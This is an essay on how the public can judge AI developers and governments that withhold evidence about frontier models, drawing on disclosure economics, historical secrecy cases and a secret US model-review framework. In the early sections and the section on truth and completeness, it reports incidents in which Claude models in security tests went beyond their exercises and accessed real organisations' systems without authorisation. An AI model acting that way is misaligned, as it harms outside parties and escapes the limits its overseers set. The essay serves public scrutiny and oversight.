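# Can secretive oversight be trusted? How the public can check institutions that withhold information about powerful technologies

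## What is withheld, by whom, and why that is a problem

Secretive oversight is the supervision of an institution by people who are allowed to see evidence that the public is not. The practice is old. Judges review surveillance in closed court, inspectors visit weapons sites under promises of confidentiality, and engineers examine telephone equipment without publishing the code inside it. These outsiders then tell the public, often very briefly, whether anything is wrong, and the public has to decide how far to trust their conclusion without seeing the evidence.

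A secretive institution is a company or public body that makes decisions affecting the public based on evidence the public may not see. The term is not a criticism, since publishing some of that evidence would do real damage. But outsiders can't tell from a refusal to publish whether an institution is careful or careless. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are now secretive institutions, withholding a great deal about what their systems can do and how they made them.

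### The parties and their documents

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written out by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. This makes frontier AI harder to inspect, because nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might help somebody do.

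The developer is the company that trains the model, and it knows the most about it. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Much of the public record from 2026 concerns Anthropic because it let outsiders in, and they then published what they could. When a developer lets no outsiders in, there are no redacted reports for the public to criticize.

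An inspector is any outside person or body with permission to see withheld evidence and report on it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, comes up most often. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for making such work more rigorous, defines the job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information". It says inspections should cover the models a company uses internally and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells. Some inspectors now work inside the companies they examine.

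Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute examines the most capable ones before deployment, according to the Foreign Office's written answer to Parliament, *USA: Anthropic* (2026). The United States has a testing framework but has not published it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one British test in some detail. The institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its practice, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute also published its own report on the incident.

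A legislature can change the law for all of these bodies, but it may see no more of the evidence than the public does. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models as one of the gaps in British law, and it gave independent verification of safety claims its own heading.

Some of the documents the public gets report on pre-release evaluations, the tests and enquiries that an inspector carries out before a model goes on sale. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers), replies to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

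The other kind is the risk report, in which a developer argues that its models pose a certain level of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations and an overall verdict. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment (the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

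Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had other unpublished data when it formed this view, so readers of the public version can judge the view only by deciding how much they trust METR.

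### Reasons for withholding

The most easily defended reason for withholding information is that publishing it would help attackers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Anyone who learned the methods could try to use them before the world's computers had moved to newer standards. The two companies themselves expect to finish that move only in the first half of 2027. Withholding these details also prevents outsiders from checking the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

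Trade secrets are harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The inspectors wrote that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave the Commons committee the same reason in a letter refusing it the full text, and added that the material was commercially sensitive.

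That reason could refer to a private harm, where a rival catches up and Anthropic loses money, or to a public one, where every developer moves faster in a race that Anthropic's own chief executive wants to slow. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, took it to mean the private harm and replied that the argument reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders cannot determine which harm a given cut prevents without reading the missing passage.

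Some evidence loses its value when it becomes public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026. The list includes the company's internal test suites and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recorded no reason for withholding these and did not review whether the company was right to do so. A plausible reason for withholding the test suites is that published test questions soon end up in training data, and after that a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers.

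The same list includes a survey of how Anthropic's staff use the company's models, which raises a privacy concern. The risk report summarizes the results. Publishing individual answers could expose employees who were frank about their own work or their managers' plans, and people who expect to be exposed are less frank in later surveys.

No institution says it is withholding information out of embarrassment, so clear cases are hard to find. The best available example is one where outsiders could not rule it out. In 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety testing, and OpenAI issued no safety document at all for GPT-4.1. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, recounts that people outside Google could not tell during those weeks whether the company had done any safety testing. There is no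 evidence that Google was hiding a bad result, and slow paperwork would have looked the same to outsiders. Unlike the other reasons for withholding information, embarrassment gets stronger the worse an institution has behaved, and an embarrassed company can usually cite one of the more respectable reasons instead.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks more trust is the wrong goal, though politicians and companies often describe it as the remedy. The Commons committee, for example, wrote of "maximising trust" and warned that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it. O'Neill's lecture to auditors, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), separates trust, which one person gives to another, from trustworthiness, which is the recipient's competence, honesty and reliability in a given matter.

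Trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed. O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is the fraudster Bernard Madoff, whose clients handed him billions and would have lost more if they had trusted him more. Misplaced suspicion can also do harm, as when some parents refused the MMR vaccine and left their children open to measles. A campaign for more trust would have helped those parents but ruined more investors, so the aim cannot simply be to increase trust. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called that "a stupid aim" and proposed to replace it with trust that people place, and refuse, intelligently.

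Deciding whether to trust somebody means asking what one is trusting them to do. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a reader might think an AI developer competent to measure its model's hacking skill but doubt that it would be candid about an alarming score.

Outsiders need evidence they can use to judge whether an institution is trustworthy. How many people already trust it doesn't help, because untrustworthy institutions have to hide what they are. O'Neill says systems of accountability, such as audits, should both push institutions to behave well and give the wider public a basis for judging them. She thinks many systems fail at the second even when they succeed at the first. For example, patients sign medical consent forms that they can't follow. AI inspection could have the same problem. METR's presence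 may well make Anthropic more careful while leaving the public with very little to judge by.

Matt Prewitt (2023), in *Why Should Institutions Be Transparent?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the phrase "trust but verify" contains the word "but" because verifying is the opposite of trusting. A public that demands to see an institution's files has stopped relying on the institution to behave well. Publication also exposes the institution's flaws to its enemies, who may read more closely than its friends. It embarrasses staff and makes recruitment harder. Prewitt therefore thinks people should demand transparency only when they reasonably suspect that an institution is using its authority illegitimately.

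He took his cue from the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that American government has become far more open over some seventy years while trust in it has collapsed. The observation offers limited support because it concerns how much people trust government, which in O'Neill's terms doesn't show whether they are right to. The decline itself is also in some doubt. O'Neill told the auditors that polls generally showed trust falling as accountability tightened, but said in the later talk that polls over time gave little evidence of a decline.

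Part of the disagreement is over what "trust" means. If it means not checking, Prewitt is right that checking ends it. But nobody can check everything, and someone who has checked a few claims and found them sound has a reason to rely on the rest, which is the sort of trust O'Neill wants. Prewitt admits that his rule has a problem, because we can't be sure an institution is acting legitimately without seeing inside it. Secrecy also hides much of the evidence that could give people reasonable grounds for suspicion. His point about enemies still holds. He contrasts an army, which has many enemies and should guard its information, with a birdwatching society, which has few and gains little by hiding anything. A company that has just found a flaw in the internet's cryptography is closer to the army.

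### Is it true, is it complete, was it proper?

Someone who has only a published statement can ask whether it is true, whether it is complete, and whether the decision behind it was proper. People can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to all three.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Staff had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the missing set in August, while gathering material to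 share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. At the start of August, a reader could have correctly confirmed all three disclosed incidents and still had the wrong total.

The corrected total also doesn't show whether Anthropic acted properly. To judge that, a person needs to know the company's reasons and have some standard of reasonable care. Anthropic explained that it had used a quicker kind of search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose fast. One can defend that choice, but one can also argue that somebody should have checked the connection before running models without their usual safeguards.

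The dispute over METR's assessment of research speed has likewise shifted to whether the withholding is proper. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. White told the committee that the company broadly agrees, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne did not contest the finding either. He replied the same day that reasons for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. If Anthropic sends it, the committee can check truth and completeness for itself, and the public will have the committee's word as well as METR's.

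## How much a clean report tells someone who cannot see the evidence

When an institution won't publish its evidence, the public can safely assume the worst only under strict conditions, which two economists worked out in 1981. The reasoning is that an institution with good evidence would show it. When the conditions fail, the public has to rely on something weaker, a clean report, in which an inspector states publicly that it found no serious fault.

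### The case for assuming the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a man selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this gains nothing by being vague, so he announces the true number.

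Economists call this result unraveling. The seller with 100 apples discloses his count so that buyers don't confuse him with sellers who have fewer. The seller with 99 then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the seller with an empty box. Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist, which he thought important because a new product often has only one maker.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can reveal or conceal each one. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats whatever the salesman holds back as unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters. Milgrom meant the model to cover regulated firms and their regulators too.

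The argument would imply that an AI developer's safety results are as bad as they could be, given what the developer has published. That conclusion depends on several premises.

The developer's statements must be true and easy to check. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman notes that nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Many safety claims are similarly hard to verify. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies often published results too vague to inform policy, and rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards.

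The developer must also lose nothing by publishing, and outsiders must know that it has something to publish. Milgrom acknowledges that these conditions are demanding. The buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a risk report can do. He also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but can't tell how much worse. Someone with only an afternoon to read a long risk report is in much the same position.

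Finally, people must treat silence as bad news and act on it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable. Many of the people they were informing were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Even a suspicious public may have little leverage. Grossman's seller loses money when buyers assume the worst, but many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers, so they cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to buy.

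### When the honest and the evasive look alike

Later economists relaxed the assumption that disclosure is free. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises their result, which is that if disclosure is costly, everyone below some threshold of quality stays silent, not just the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that the cost has to outweigh what the discloser would gain, so a small cost may not be enough. The cost plainly outweighs the gain for a company that could prove its competence only by publishing a way to attack the internet's cryptography.

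In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers also withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one situation he studied, outsiders can't tell whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version, in which a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive. Sellers announce good results but keep quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller's test went badly or was inconclusive. Outsiders had the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the weeks before Google published its safety results.

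The public also learns less from an institution's silence when more sound institutions have good reasons to keep their results private. Suppose 80 of 100 institutions are sound and publish their results unless they have a legitimate reason not to, while the other 20 never publish. If no sound institution has such a reason, silence proves a fault. If a quarter of them do, 20 sound institutions are silent alongside the 20 faulty ones, so a silent institution is as likely to be sound as not. If half do, two-thirds of the silent institutions are sound. If they all do, every institution is silent, and the public learns nothing from silence beyond what it already knew, that 80% of institutions are sound.

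An evasive institution therefore benefits when honest ones have a good excuse that it can also use. It also benefits when that excuse is defined broadly, because outsiders then expect more of the honest institutions to use it.

### Bayer CropScience's security claim

On 28 August 2008, a tank for treating pesticide waste exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated, and its chairman gave Congress the preliminary findings in Bresland (2009), *Testimony of John S. Bresland*. The explosion threw the tank about 50 feet through the plant. Operators had regularly bypassed three safety interlocks, with their managers' knowledge, to make up for an undersized heater.

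Another tank, roughly 80 feet away in the opposite direction, held 13,800 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Bresland thought only chance had determined which way the exploding tank flew. According to AP, staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that if a projectile had hit the MIC tank, the consequences "could have eclipsed" Bhopal.

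The Board could not order Bayer to change anything. Bresland told Congress that the Board's only real tool was the concern of the public, Congress and other interested parties. A rule against publication could therefore deprive the Board of that tool, even if Bayer handed over every document.

In January 2009 the Board's investigators began asking how much MIC the plant kept and whether it could use something else. Some managers at Bayer CropScience first thought that a 2002 maritime security law allowed them to refuse, according to its chief executive in Buckner (2009), *Statement of William B. Buckner*. About a week later the company decided that it had to answer the Board, but that the law could stop the Board from discussing sensitive material in public. Burton's *Courage, Bayer CropScience Style* quotes a press report that Bayer claimed its barge dock brought the entire 400-acre site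 under the law.

Buckner said the company had legitimate security concerns. He also admitted that it wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid pressure to store less MIC, and that it had acted partly from "a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring in the first place". The Federation of American Scientists (2009) called his candour unusual but thought the behaviour he described was normal.

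In Bayer's defence, Buckner said the company had given the Board the sensitive information and had never asked it to cancel a public hearing, and that the Coast Guard, not Bayer, decided what the Board could release. After critics accused Bayer of marking too many documents as sensitive, he accepted that companies needed clearer guidance. He also feared that the security rules would have kept Bayer from fully defending its precautions in a public debate, which is a fair complaint that an honest company would also make.

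But the public couldn't check Buckner's assurances. He told Congress that the layers of protection around the MIC tank had worked as intended, and that the law might prevent him from describing many of them publicly. One visible layer was a steel mesh "blast blanket". Bresland said the Board was still waiting for Bayer's documents on what the blanket could withstand, and that without them it was difficult to judge how much danger the tank had been in.

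The secrecy claim did not stop the debate. The Coast Guard and the Board settled what the Board could say at its public meeting that April. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Committees Request Full Review Of Bayer's Continued Use* records that committee chairmen then asked the Board to study how Bayer could reduce or eliminate its MIC. Bayer's motives came out because two people had died and Congress held a hearing. One case exposed this way can't show how common such mixed motives are. But until Buckner testified, outsiders had little way to tell that Bayer had any motive besides concern about terrorism.

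### Putting a number on a clean report

When silence is hard to interpret, it makes sense to send in someone who can see the evidence. The more likely that person was to find and report any fault, the more their clean report tells the public.

Let p be the chance, before any inspection, that an institution is sound, meaning that it has no serious fault. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that an inspector sees a serious fault if there is one, recognises it and reports it publicly. Assume for now that sound institutions always pass. A clean report can then come about in two ways. Either the institution is sound, which has probability p, or it has a fault that the inspector failed to report, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). By Bayes' rule, the chance that an institution with a clean report is sound is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

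**p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))**

The detection rate is the product of three chances. Access is the chance that the inspector sees the evidence of the fault. Skill is the chance that an inspector who sees the evidence recognises the fault, and candour is the chance that an inspector who recognises the fault says so in public.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 institutions are sound, so p is 0.8. With access of 0.9, inspectors see the relevant evidence at 180 of the 200 faulty ones. With skill of 0.7, they recognise the fault at 126 of those. With candour of 0.9, they report about 113. The remaining 87 faulty institutions get clean reports along with the 800 sound ones, so an institution with a clean report has a 90% chance of being sound.

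If candour falls to 0.3, perhaps because inspectors fear losing access or the companies edit their reports, inspectors report only 38 of the 126 faults they recognise. About 162 faulty institutions then get clean reports, and the chance that an institution with a clean report is sound falls to 83%.

| Access | Skill | Candour | Detection rate | Chance of soundness after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
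| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The public was 80% confident before the inspection. A clean report from the candid inspector raises that to 90%, halving the remaining doubt, while one from the less candid inspector raises it only to 83%. Even with perfect access and skill, the less candid inspector could raise it only to 85%, because the detection rate can never exceed its weakest factor. A more suspicious reader, who starts at 50%, would move to 70% after a clean report from the candid inspector and 55% after one from the other.

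These inputs are illustrative. A reader seldom knows any of them, and an inspector may not know how much of the evidence it has seen, since it can't count the documents nobody showed it. The formula is still useful for seeing which improvements would matter.

It also rests on assumptions that can fail, such as that sound institutions always pass. If inspectors wrongly fail one sound institution in ten, the chance that an institution with a clean report is sound falls only from 90% to 89% in the first example. Bad reports become much less reliable, because a bad report no longer proves that there is a fault, and about 41% of the institutions that receive one are sound. A company that disputes a bad report may therefore be right, and the public needs to see some of the reasons behind the verdict.

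A single detection rate for all faults is also too generous. An accidental fault may be easy to see, but a company that knows about a fault can steer inspectors away from it. The formula uses the average rate across faulty institutions, so a reader who mainly fears deliberate deception should use a lower one. The starting probability may need adjusting too, because companies that invite inspectors may be more careful than the rest, or may have a good idea of what the inspectors will find.

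Improving one factor can also worsen another. A company might offer an inspector complete access in return for more control over what the inspector publishes. If access rose from 0.9 to 1 and candour fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the detection rate would drop from 0.57 to 0.42. The public would then have less reason to rely on a clean report, even though the inspector would know more. Adding a second inspector helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses.

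Clean reports also go out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models people who hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing. When certifying an observation costs money, people pay to certify fresh observations but stay silent if theirs are stale enough. An AI developer may change its model or its safeguards soon after an inspection, so a report on the July version is weaker evidence about the version on sale in December.

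### Reviews that disappear

So far we have assumed that every inspection ends in a published report. Suppose instead that a company can tell how a review is likely to turn out and withdraw before it ends, and that nobody announces the withdrawal. Bad reports are then never published, because any company about to receive one withdraws.

If half of the 1,000 institutions commission a review, and sound and faulty ones are equally likely to do so, 400 sound institutions and 100 faulty ones will be under review. With the better inspector from the table, about 57 of the faulty ones withdraw after learning that they will fail. The public sees 443 clean reports and no bad ones. An institution with a clean report still has a 90% chance of being sound, because the 57 that withdrew would not have received one anyway.

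Inspectors found a serious fault at each of the 57 institutions whose reviews were withdrawn, but these are now among 557 institutions with no report, most of which never asked for a review. About 72% of the 557 are sound, so a missing report lowers a reader's estimate only from 80% to 72%. If only one institution in ten commissions a review, the figure is 79%, and a missing report is almost no evidence of a fault.

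*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar trick with trading records. If investors don't know how long someone traded privately before asking them for money, that person can leave out a run of poor returns and claim a shorter record.

A clean report is also weaker evidence if an institution can withdraw from one inspection and quietly try another inspector. Suppose a faulty institution can approach three inspectors in turn, each with a detection rate of 0.57 and each likely to miss different faults. The chance that at least one will pass it is about 82%. A clean report then implies an 83% chance that the institution is sound, the same as a report from the inspector with low candour, even though all three inspectors were fully willing to report what they found.

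A public notice at the start of each review would fix much of this. Readers would know which companies had begun a review but produced no report, and could reasonably suspect them, as Grossman's buyers suspect the unlabelled box. That suspicion would not be proof, because some companies would have stopped for innocent reasons, such as cost or a cancelled product.

### Whether secrecy makes an institution worse

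The calculations above treat the chance that an institution is sound as fixed, but *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) gives a reason to think that secrecy lowers it over time. Kantrowitz was writing about military technology, and he argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a country gains more from its own openness than its adversaries do, even though they can read what it publishes.

His argument depends on distinguishing ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. A secret project has no outside critics, so the dispute becomes a political fight and the stronger side wins, often while using scientific language.

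Kantrowitz thought secrecy also corrupts an organisation gradually, as staff see colleagues get away with using it to hide failures or advance themselves. A new organisation created in an emergency can therefore be secretive and still work well for a while, which is how he explained the success of secret science in the Second World War.

Kantrowitz's evidence is thin. He observes that technology advanced fastest in the most open societies, but these had many other advantages, and he doesn't track any secret organisation as it gets worse. His best example is cryptography. A former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had objected that a few mathematicians working in the open might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if those mathematicians could find what other countries' secret agencies had missed, they might also find what the NSA had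 missed.

Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy can help an organisation try ideas that an open one would reject. In their mathematical model, a researcher wants to test a risky idea, and a manager would take much of the blame if it went wrong. In an open agency, the researcher must ask first, and the manager refuses. In a secretive agency, she can run a pilot study without telling him, accept most of the risk herself, and go to him only if the results are good.

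One of their cases is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. It began as a fairly open Air Force project, and the Air Force secretary wouldn't allow even a mock-up without his approval. Its supporters then planned to announce its cancellation and secretly restart it under the CIA. This is good evidence that an open process held the project back, but weaker evidence that secrecy rescued it, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed policymakers' minds about satellites anyway.

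The other case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, in which researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. Joseph and Poznansky openly connect the two cases. They expect secretive agencies to produce more radical successes, but also more failed projects and some shameful ones.

Joseph and Poznansky's model answers part of Kantrowitz's case, since it predicts that secret researchers will abandon ideas that fail in testing. MKULTRA's head, Sidney Gottlieb, did conclude that the drugs were too unpredictable to use, but only after about a decade of experiments. The prediction also depends on managers choosing researchers who will report their own failures honestly. Joseph and Poznansky call such researchers "unscrupulous patriots" because they must care about the result but be willing to ignore the ethics of how they achieve it.

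The reply's account of supervision makes Kantrowitz's worry more serious. In its model, a manager may choose not to monitor a secret project, even when monitoring would be free and perfectly accurate, because he would have to stop the project if he looked. By not looking, he can benefit if it succeeds and plead ignorance if it causes a scandal. CIA director Allen Dulles exempted MKULTRA from financial controls. After an Army employee unknowingly took LSD and later died, investigators criticised that experiment but did not extend their audit to the whole programme.

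If years of secrecy reduced the chance of soundness from 80% to 60%, a clean report from the better inspector would raise it only to 78%, slightly below the original 80%. The inspector's access would probably get worse too. Someone who asked Dulles about MKULTRA's worst experiments could have received truthful answers and learned nothing, because Dulles had arranged not to know about them.

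## Secret findings and secret rules

While MKULTRA was running, the public couldn't ask for an audit because people didn't know the program existed. Someone reading a redacted AI safety report is better off, since they know the report exists, roughly what it covers and who removed the rest. Most Americans are currently somewhere in between, because they can find out that their government reviews AI models before release, but not what a model has to do to pass.

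An institution can withhold its findings, the rule it uses to judge them, or the existence of the whole process. If it withholds only the findings, outsiders can still argue about whether the rule is strict enough and apply it in their own tests. If it withholds the rule, they learn little even from a published verdict, because "passed" could mean almost anything. If it hides the whole process, they don't know there is anything to ask about.

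Readers who can't see the rule that reviewers follow can't tell how much a clean report should raise their confidence. Suppose again that 80% of institutions are sound. Reviewers test only for faults related to hacking and never miss one, but half of all serious faults are of other kinds. The detection rate is then 0.5, and a pass raises the chance that an institution is sound to 89%. If the reviewers tested for every kind of fault and missed none, a pass would raise it to 100%.

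### Shallow and deep secrets

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The sort of people matters because ten colleagues from one office are less likely to challenge a bad decision than a group that includes a judge or a member of the opposition.

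In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding their methods for attacking cryptography. This is a shallow secret because the public knows what kind of information is being withheld, so anyone who thinks this was the wrong choice can say so.

Dennis Thompson (1999), a political theorist, starts *Democratic Secrecy* with a dilemma. Some policies that citizens would support can work only in secret, but citizens can't judge a policy they can't see. Thompson argues that a government may keep a policy secret if it decided in public to do so. For example, a city council can publicly debate whether the police should use unmarked cars and still keep the cars' locations secret. The government must justify the secrecy in a public process, not just announce it, so that people have a chance to reject the justification.

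The test is harder to apply when an announcement would give the secret away. If a spy agency announced that it was withholding its work on a particular cipher, its targets would stop using that cipher. The agency could say only that it tries to break foreign codes, but a more general announcement gives people less to dispute.

### The American review of AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and security, published three days later in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued over the secrecy, and its *Complaint* (2026) describes the two provisions that matter most here. The first required agencies to create "a classified benchmarking process" to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The second required them to agree a voluntary framework with developers, under which the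 government would get up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before release, and selected "trusted partners" would get it before the general public. Agencies had 60 days to do both.

The order made the benchmarking secret but left the framework unclassified. It also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

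The government already had a testing body that published its work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the latest on 1 May. About a week after the order, news reports citing unnamed people claimed that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

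One objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported giving the NSA a role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

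The instruction seems to have stayed in effect. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research by November, and Congress had been asking why since August. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. By then, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff reported informally to a White House office.

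Meanwhile the government had shown developers that it could restrict access to their models without a framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The department then let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, without naming them or explaining how it chose them, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed around the same time, without any public order, to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners. Other developers may well have concluded that refusing a voluntary review would be unwise.

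On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders couldn't confirm even the timing. The White House said the framework was on time, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) thought the deadline for the benchmark had slipped.

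The next day officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on people briefed on those meetings, gives the fullest account of the text. A covered model is one that has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks and is closed, meaning that its developer doesn't let others download it. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and contains an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on which employees could use it and a log of everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

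### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also sought the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government launched in July. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it could not answer within the usual 20 days because its resources were limited.

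Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to move quickly. It argued that each new model was being reviewed under rules the public would see too late, if ever. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. Outside court, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter urging the release of the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Congressional Democrats asked for it again in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

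In mid-September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages as the government's first response to the suit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reproduced the first twenty, which were almost entirely grey boxes. He learned very little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the conversation.

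The two sides agreed in September on what the government would produce, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the administration declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the letter and its attached index. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, claiming that they couldn't separate out any part for release.

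The index is still informative, because the law makes an agency describe each record it withholds. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials gave AI companies the names of trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. These records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The government cites a draft executive order from May for its legal authority, and it withheld that draft too. The index lists nothing described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

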